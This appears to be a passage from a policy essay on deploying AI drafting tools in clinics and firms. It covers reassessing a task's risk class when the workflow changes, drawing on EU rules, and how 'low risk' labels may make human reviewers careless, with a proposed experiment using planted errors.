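Letting AI choose what people read is a riskier way to save time. In the test by Basu and colleagues, a setup that missed only a few hazards would have saved clinicians little reading. A clinic that can't hire more reviewers might do better to limit the number of drafts, for example by using the model only for messages about appointments and bills, where mistakes do less harm and patients will probably notice them.

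### When the workflow changes

A task's class depends on how the work is arranged, which can change quickly. A clinic moves its visit notes from the look-up class to the unchecked class when it starts deleting recordings to save storage. An internal memo enters the counterparty class when a colleague pastes it into a brief. If a firm feeds summaries of judgments into an agent that writes advice letters, each judgment remains available, but no person reads the summary when an error would be easiest to see.

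This is a serious objection to any permanent list of approved tasks. EU rules address a similar problem. A business that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's obligations. If several components together influence a decision, the European Commission would assess them as one system, even if each would be exempt alone. An employer could likewise sort the whole chain by risk, from the first draft to the person who acts on the result, and do so again whenever it changes the model, the recipient, the reviewer or the record.

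Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that organisations repeating an assessment keep what they have learned about the model and assess only the new use and context. A hospital that has measured how often an AI scribe invents details in mock consultations can reuse that figure when the notes start going to patients. It would have to ask again who will check the notes and what would happen if an error were missed.

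### How labels affect reviewers

Telling reviewers that a task is low-risk may make them careless, because people who expect few errors have less reason to look for them. If the low risk depended on careful review, the label would then make the task riskier.

The danger is smallest in the automatic class, where the program runs every time, whatever anyone believes. In the look-up class, the label should name the action that makes the task acceptable, such as "compare each quotation with the recording", not an overall grade such as "low risk". Managers can also plant a few errors in ordinary work, tell reviewers that they do this, and have a second person ready to stop any of them that a reviewer approves.

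These precautions are plausible, but the experiments on reviewers did not test them. A hospital could test the labels by giving the same message drafts, some with planted errors, to three randomly chosen groups of doctors. One group would see the drafts marked "low risk", another would see an instruction to read the patient's message first, and the third would see no label. The hospital should drop the "low risk" label if that group missed more errors than the others, and keep the instruction only if it helped doctors catch errors.
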